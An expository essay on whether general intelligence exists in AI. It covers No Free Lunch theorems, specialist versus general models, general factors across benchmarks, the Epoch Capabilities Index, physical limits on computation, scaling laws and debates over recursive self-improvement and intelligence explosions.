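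The theorem therefore rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at most of the problems that actually occur. It also doesn't favor specialists as such, because a chess program is no better than random search either when averaged over every possible problem. A correct assumption about the problems you will face does help, and it can be narrow or broad.

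Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against dismissing the theorems. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely in the real world, but he argues that knowing they aren't doesn't tell you which method to use. If you average over all the ways in which some problems could be more likely than others, every method again does equally well. You have to know something about which problems are more likely, as the person opening boxes had to know that coins start from an end.

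Simplicity is one candidate for a broad pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data sets are far easier to compress than random ones, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks as images, then trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still learned from them, and Goldblum and colleagues proved limits on the networks' error on new examples. GPT-3 also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, as did language models with no training.

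These experiments do not prove that simple patterns will continue. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that anyone who assumes some problems are more likely than others needs to justify that assumption. This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of how the past can be a guide to the future. The problem is serious, but it doesn't support LeCun's position, because a system specialized for protein folding also has to assume that new proteins will resemble those it has learned from.

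### Do specialists win at equal cost?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task gets less, and with infinitely many tasks each gets nothing. This argument is correct if the tasks have nothing in common.

Suppose a hundred tasks each take 11 units of learning, and 10 of those units, such as learning to read, are the same for every task. A hundred specialists need 1,100 units, while a single system that learns the common part once needs 110. If only 1 unit is common, the single system needs 1,001, which saves very little. For someone with only one task to do, a specialist is always better because it needs only 11 units. Whether a general system takes less learning than specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks share and how many of them are needed.

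Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but note that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict protein structures. They expect that a system that also does other jobs will match such a specialist only if it develops specialised parts of its own. That condition makes the prediction hard to test, since they could attribute almost any success by a general system to specialised parts.

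Recent comparisons more often favour general systems, but hardly any give both systems equal resources. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The general model, o3, passed the threshold for a gold medal without contest-specific strategies, and it scored higher than o1-ioi, which used strategies that people had designed for the contest. It also generated only 1,000 candidate solutions per problem, whereas o1-ioi generated 10,000 for each part of a problem. However, o3 was a later model, so the result doesn't show how well a specialist would have done with the same development effort.

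Specialisation has since helped in the same contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a team that first experimented with a general version of its model, then used what it had learned to build a version specifically for the 2026 olympiad. The specialised version beat the highest human score. It was still a language model, so the team had specialised a broad system rather than started with a narrow one.

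*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about interpreting experimental evidence. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models 25.0%. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compared a large general model with a biology model trained on essentially the same biological data. On a protein fluorescence task, the general model scored 78.14 and the biology model 2.57. But the general model was much larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language. Neither comparison can separate the benefits of breadth from those of model size.

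The medical evidence on whether specialised models outperform general ones is mixed. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, experts at several centres rated answers without knowing which system had produced them, and preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to two specialised medical systems. In a similar blind test on simulated patients, experts gave *GastroGPT*, a model customised for gastroenterology, an average of 8.3 out of 10, while the general models it was compared with got between 5.6 and 7.8.

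A fairer test would train a general model and a specialist of the same size on the same new material. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small model trained only on 60,000 artificial examples of an engineering calculation. The paper does not compare it with a general model, and calls the advantage of such narrow training an open question.

The closest thing to a fair test is *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), which compared general and medical models on interpreting medical images. After the same additional training, the general models did better on kinds of data that the training had not covered. The difference was small, and its 95% confidence interval reached down to zero, but it is some evidence that broad training helps even with specialised tasks.

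A single model can also perform worse when it has to handle many domains. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models of 2025 as agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Most did 10% to 30% worse on average in a general setting than in settings designed for one domain, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did more than 60% worse on reasoning tasks. The models were the same in both settings, so developers may be able to get part of the benefit of specialisation by narrowing the job they give to a general model.

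## Do different abilities rise together in people and in AI models?

In people, different abilities tend to rise together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test also tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked quite different. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across cultures and with many sets of tests. They call it the *positive manifold*, meaning that every test in a set correlates positively with every other. A correlation, written r, is 1 when one set of scores predicts the other exactly and 0 when it doesn't help predict the other at all. At r = 0.5, people who are well above average on one test are typically only half as far above average on the other, so someone can be excellent at mathematics and still be poor at spelling.

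Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general intelligence, *g*, behind all the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the long argument over this idea and applies the same statistical methods to AI models.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose several hundred people take five tests. A statistician rescales each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes them comparable. The total variance is then 5. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from person to person, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If its variance is 3, it accounts for 3/5, or 60%, of the variation in the scores. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those that don't correlate with the first, and so on.

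The share is easy to work out when all K tests correlate with one another at the same r, because the best weights are then equal. If you simply add up the scores, the variance of the sum is K for the tests themselves, plus r for each of the K(K − 1) ways of pairing one test with another. Giving each test a weight of 1/√K divides this by K and leaves 1 + (K − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, that is

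(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five tests all correlate at 0.875, the first component therefore accounts for 4.5/5, or 90%, of the variance. At r = 0.5 the share is 60%, and even five unrelated tests give 20%, because each component then accounts for a fifth. With a very large number of tests the share is close to r itself, so the same correlations produce a higher share in a small set of tests. Krakauer reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% in people.

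*Factor analysis* is a closely related method that excludes the variance unique to each test. Researchers call the leading result of either method the "general factor."

Both methods describe how the members of a group differ from one another. If everyone gained 20 marks on every test, the correlations would stay the same even though everyone had improved. An ability that everyone has to the same degree doesn't show up in the results, however important it is. The correlations also depend on which group is tested. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged three to twelve, because both increase with age, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds.

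### Three explanations for the same correlations

Spearman's explanation was that all the tests draw on one shared capacity. He thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed processing speed, the efficiency of nerve cells or a particular network in the brain. If half the variance in each test's scores comes from the shared capacity and half from skills specific to that test, any two tests will correlate at 0.5.

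Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping samples of small abilities could produce the same result. If the mind had 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 500 of them at random, any two tests would share about 250. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5, even though nothing in the mind corresponded to general intelligence.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If two abilities start out uncorrelated and each then gains a quarter of the other's starting value, their correlation becomes 0.47.

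When five tests have correlations of this size, the first component explains nearly 60% of the variance, regardless of what caused the correlations. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *psychometric g*, which is a statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson and van der Maas can accept that psychometric g exists while denying that psychological g does.

The evidence for psychometric g is strong. It predicts educational attainment, health and job performance. General factors from independently designed test batteries also correlate with one another above 0.95. We would expect this if the batteries all measured the same real thing, but Thomson's model predicts it too. In the imaginary mind with 1,000 abilities, the totals from two separate batteries of 20 tests each would correlate at about 0.95, because each battery samples nearly all of the abilities.

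Other psychologists, including Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner, objected that a single factor hides distinct abilities worth knowing about. John Carroll surveyed a large number of factor-analytic studies and concluded that abilities form a hierarchy, with the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

The three explanations have different implications for making a mind more intelligent. If there is one shared capacity, improving it improves every ability. On Thomson's account, improving one small ability helps only with the tests that use it, so a general gain takes many separate improvements. If abilities reinforce one another, a gain in one can spread to the rest, but only while the mind is still developing.

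### Benchmarks as mental tests

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared model rankings across pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

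The largest early study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor general achievement rather than general intelligence. It resembled the knowledge and skills that people acquire through education, and they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

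Studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, which is about a method of evaluating AI, contrasts this single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that do not cover all the relevant abilities.

More recent models still show a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark correlated with this factor at more than 0.76. The researchers see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since it suggests that many of them measure much the same thing.

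### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the entries were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The first component explained 90% of the variance.

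He then left out the science benchmark and analysed four periods separately. The last period begins with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
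| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the last period contains only four models. Krakauer normally tests a component by shuffling the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times, to see how large a component chance alone can produce. He could not run this test with four models and four benchmarks. For the seven models of the previous period, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance produces large components more easily when there are fewer models. The 64% could therefore reflect a fairly strong general factor or none. The second component did not pass the test in any group that Krakauer could test.

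Krakauer has better evidence for a smaller decline. Across all five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. He attributes the decline to developers pursuing different priorities, for instance by training models specifically to write code.

But the share can also fall when the models become more alike. Suppose each score reflects a model's general ability plus random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, any two benchmarks correlate at 100/109, or 0.92, and the first component of five benchmarks explains 93% of the variance. If the gaps between models shrink until that standard deviation is 4, the correlation drops to 16/25, or 0.64, and the share to 71%, even though no model has specialised. Several of Krakauer's benchmarks were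 approaching their maximum scores, which also brings the models' scores closer together, so we can't tell from his figures which explanation is right.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor conceals trade-offs. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that improving one ability weakens another. The average is not evidence for this, because removing the factor would produce an average of about −1/4 even without trade-offs. The factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves each model with scores that must add up to roughly zero.

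After the general factor was removed, scores on competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and scores on arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so some narrower skills may well exist. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science was unstable, falling from 0.92 within the second period to 0.13 within the third.

### What else makes scores rise together?

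Newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample with models from both 2023 and 2025 is like a sample of children that mixes toddlers with teenagers. Epoch AI warns that this tends to strengthen the correlations between benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates.

Krakauer dealt with the problem by predicting each model's score from its release date and analysing only how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After removing its effect, the first component of the five core benchmarks still explained 77% of the remaining variance, down from 90% before the adjustment, and every correlation remained positive. Progress over time therefore does not fully explain the general factor.

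However, models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. He built a statistical model in which size contributes to several abilities, and those abilities determine benchmark scores, with some error. After accounting for complexity, it fitted a large set of public results better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than size-based methods that ignore error.

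If Kearns is right, developers can raise many abilities at once by building larger models, which is much of what people mean when they say that intelligence scales. This would not show that the models have a single underlying ability. Separate traits can rise together because they share a cause, as when better nutrition makes children both taller and better at school.

Training data could have a similar effect. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has seen more of it has probably seen more law, chemistry and computer code. Its scores in all three subjects will go up even if no skill carries over between them. Developers also know which benchmarks other people will use to judge their models. A company with enough money can work on all of them, while a poorer one falls behind on all of them, which again produces a positive manifold.

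### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is of little use for tracking progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a bad model and a terrible one may both score 0%, while a good model and an excellent one may both score 100%. They developed a method for joining benchmarks, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model.

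The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers. If some students took both papers, their results show which was harder. In the same way, models with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to compare models that have only one of the two. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

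1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%.

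A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the known scores. Before this, Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing, as its *Included benchmarks* describes. On a test with four options per question, for example, a score of 25% counts as zero.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. The index is meant to be an interval scale, like Celsius, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether the steps are equal also depends on the curve chosen for the formula. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's task time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, so equal gains in the index went with increasingly large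 gains in task length.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without this kind of reasoning have gained about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Small differences in score don't reliably show which model is ahead. For example, the 90% intervals for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) largely overlap.

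The index would rank models even if their abilities were unrelated, because its formula gives each model only one capability value. A specialist can therefore get a low score. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has an ECI of 95.6. Llama 2-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many parameters, scores higher at 98.4, although their intervals overlap. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks.

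Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to show some of what the single number leaves out. *Domain-specific ECI* puts them on a common scale by fixing the same two models at 130 and 150. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as you would expect from a model with a general score of 160, but less well than that model in other areas.

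### General capability and "Claudiness"

The best evidence that one number can summarize much of a model's performance is that it predicts individual benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the scores predicted by the index closely match models' actual scores. It also reports a principal component analysis of the underlying data, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights.

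Half is much less than Krakauer's 90%, but he used only five benchmarks, and his models covered a wide range of ability. The larger set's figure is within the usual human range of 40% to 60%. Neither comparison is exact. Epoch AI filled gaps in its data with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author looked at the weights and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

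Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

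The two worlds produce much the same benchmark scores, just as Spearman's and Thomson's explanations produce the same correlations. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, since they would have less reason to buy it if general ability improved every skill. But this evidence is not conclusive, because specialised training might also improve other skills.

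A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still correlated with general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

Neither world implies that progress will stop near the human level. Epoch AI doubts there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train models for. In the contingent world, though, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress continues only while investment does.

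### Uneven abilities

AI models' abilities are uneven by human standards, even though there is a strong general factor among models. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on versions of three tests that psychologists use with people. In one of them, Raven's matrices, you look at a grid of patterns and work out the missing one. People got about 81% right when the patterns were pictures, but a group of nine people got only about 44% when they were strings of letters and symbols. The models did better with text than with pictures.

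In another test, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen boxes that can't contain one. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened. The models had a complete record of their moves but still made mistakes when they had to read the boxes from an image. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images alone and 0.989 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy version, and its scores varied by almost that much between runs.

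Yet a model's average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. A general factor in models is compatible with weaknesses that all models share. If every model lost 40 points whenever a task used images, the gap between images and text would be huge, but the models would rank in the same order on both and the correlation would not change. For the same reason, a general factor doesn't measure how a model compares with a person. The same study also contains a hint of a separate visual ability. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation with the general average, at 0.09, but correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later ARC-AGI puzzle set. The 0.87 figure comes from only six models.

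Current models also rank differently on different tests. In the table of results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one model gets 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where two others get 65.6% and 67.7%. On reading charts it gets 71.0%, and they get 44.8% and 64.4%. Differences in percentages between tests prove little on their own, because one test may be harder. The best score in the table is 89.3% on a test of using a computer and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance jobs, but nobody knows which scores on the two would show equal ability.

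The ranking of models can change even within a single test. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, the top model on a checklist scored 66.1%, while another scored 61.2%. But the other model came first on the Elo scale, which rates models by their head-to-head results, with 1,800 points to 1,785.

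## Can intelligence grow without limit?

People can agree that intelligence has a ceiling and still disagree about how far above human ability it is and how quickly returns diminish on the way up. Similarly, the first official world record for the men's 100 metres, set in 1912, was 10.6 seconds, and Usain Bolt's 2009 record is 9.58. There must be a limit, since nobody can run the race in no time, but we can't infer from this how far below 9.58 seconds the limit lies or how much training the next hundredth of a second will take.

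Intelligence almost certainly has a limit for any machine of a given size and energy supply. The maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure is partly a convention, but physics also limits how much a machine can compute.

### What physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

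Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. An ordinary circuit erases many bits every time it multiplies two numbers, so this ratio overstates the waste. If it erases 1,000 bits per operation, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but not thousands of times less.

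Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second, it gets about 35 times as many operations per joule as the H100, but each operation still uses about 7 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even that minimum is not absolute, because it applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure by working reversibly, although engineers have yet to build a large machine of this kind.

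Other limits concern speed. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd used a later theorem about how fast a quantum system can change state to put the maximum for a kilogram at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is more than 10³⁵ times the speed of an H100. Lloyd's ideal computer would turn its entire mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the figure isn't an engineering target.

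These figures are strong evidence that the brain is nowhere near the physical limits of computing. We can infer much less from them about intelligence, because extra computation may achieve very little. If each extra move of lookahead doubles the work, a planner with 10³⁵ times as much computation can look only 116 moves further ahead.

### What ten times the compute buys

Developers have measured the benefits of more computation most carefully for language models, which learn by predicting the next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Their error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next word. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

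*Neural scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how the loss falls as developers use bigger models, more data and more computation. For computation C, a typical law is

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because writers' word choices aren't fully predictable. The rest is the reducible error. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws in 2020. They used a formula without a floor and found an exponent b of about 0.05 for computation.

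With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites these laws as evidence against explosive growth. He adds that most researchers who study them expect the trends to slow, and that a shortage of one input, such as data, can hold back the rest.

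But the loss is a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose the reducible error falls from 1 to 0.89. The model then gives the right word a probability about 11.5% higher on average. Over 100 words these gains multiply, making the whole passage about 50,000 times as probable. You can't infer from either number whether the model can now find a fault in a computer program. Nor can you tell from the average which predictions improved. In the line "17 × 24 = 408", only the answer requires any arithmetic, so a model that learns to multiply may barely reduce its average loss.

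The effect of compute looks quite different on broader measures of ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points whenever compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 5 points go with a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, so 15 points mean tasks eight times as long. This calculation combines two rough averages and probably overstates the effect of compute, because models trained with more of it also tend to be newer and better designed. Still, the gain from a tenfold increase can look tiny or huge depending on the scale.

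Thorstad also points to a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's task time horizon, introduced the year after his article, has grown exponentially, though task length may not measure intelligence. Linear gains in chess ratings also amount to exponential growth of a kind. A player with a 400-point Elo lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred.

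Scaling laws for text also leave out much of what developers now do. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies have published little about how performance scales with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training they use to produce reasoning models.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the required assumption in 2010. His *proportionality thesis*, which Thorstad quotes, is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines.

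Suppose we can measure intelligence on a ratio scale, and each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After 50 generations, the machines are 117 times as intelligent as the first. If each percentage gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level. But diminishing returns do not always impose a limit. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), intelligence can grow without limit, although a million generations raise it only about fourfold.

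The time each generation takes also matters. If the first takes a year and every later one takes half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a week, that is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that intelligence can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, which rules out slow experiments or construction. Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

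Chalmers supports his thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did.

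Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Artificial researchers would also be left with the harder discoveries, so their talents would not stop research from becoming more difficult.

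Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the other tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad expects some part of AI development, such as building chip factories or supplying electricity, to slow down the rest. He also warns against assuming that a past growth trend will continue. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

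Computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes a similar point with growth rates. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level, the growth is exponential. If the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of the level, intelligence at time T grows roughly like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines has the diminishing returns seen in chess, and thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have to show otherwise.

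These are good arguments against Good's word "unquestionably", but they don't show that an intelligence explosion won't happen. Thorstad's example of computer chips can support either side. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on the best chips still rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022 because the industry spent far more on research. Harder problems slow progress only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for them, and AI could supply much more effort. Whether it supplies enough can be settled partly by measurement.

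### Does AI's help with AI research sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They follow the effects of a small improvement around a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains itself if

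(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

For the first term they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the third they use the 6.5 from the capabilities index, assuming that better algorithms help as much as extra compute. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

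Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. The index then rises by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research productivity, research effort grows by about 1%, which is enough to make algorithms another 1% more efficient, and so on indefinitely.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what sixteen successive gains of 9% would produce. Sixteen gains of 15% would make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the benefit per point is increasing.

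A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, an initial improvement of 1% leads to another of about 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total approaches 2.5%. A loop that returned exactly half of each improvement would eventually double the pace of progress, but would not increase it further.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models completed without help only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. On benchmarks, models have similar success rates on tasks that would take a person several hours, though he acknowledges that the tasks are not the same. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*,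 argues that running many copies of a model in parallel solves problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone requires two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and it must do more work per unit of computation on the tasks it has already taken over. Tadepalli finds that the first kind of progress is probably fast enough and that the second is borderline. When he drew the uncertain quantities at random, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. That figure reflects how little anyone knows about the inputs, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

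In November 2026, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but regards that figure as very uncertain. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

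Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other companies go faster. He also said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to determine by how much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who think spending on computing explains Anthropic's progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but companies also use a lot of computing to run experiments and the AI systems that assist their researchers.

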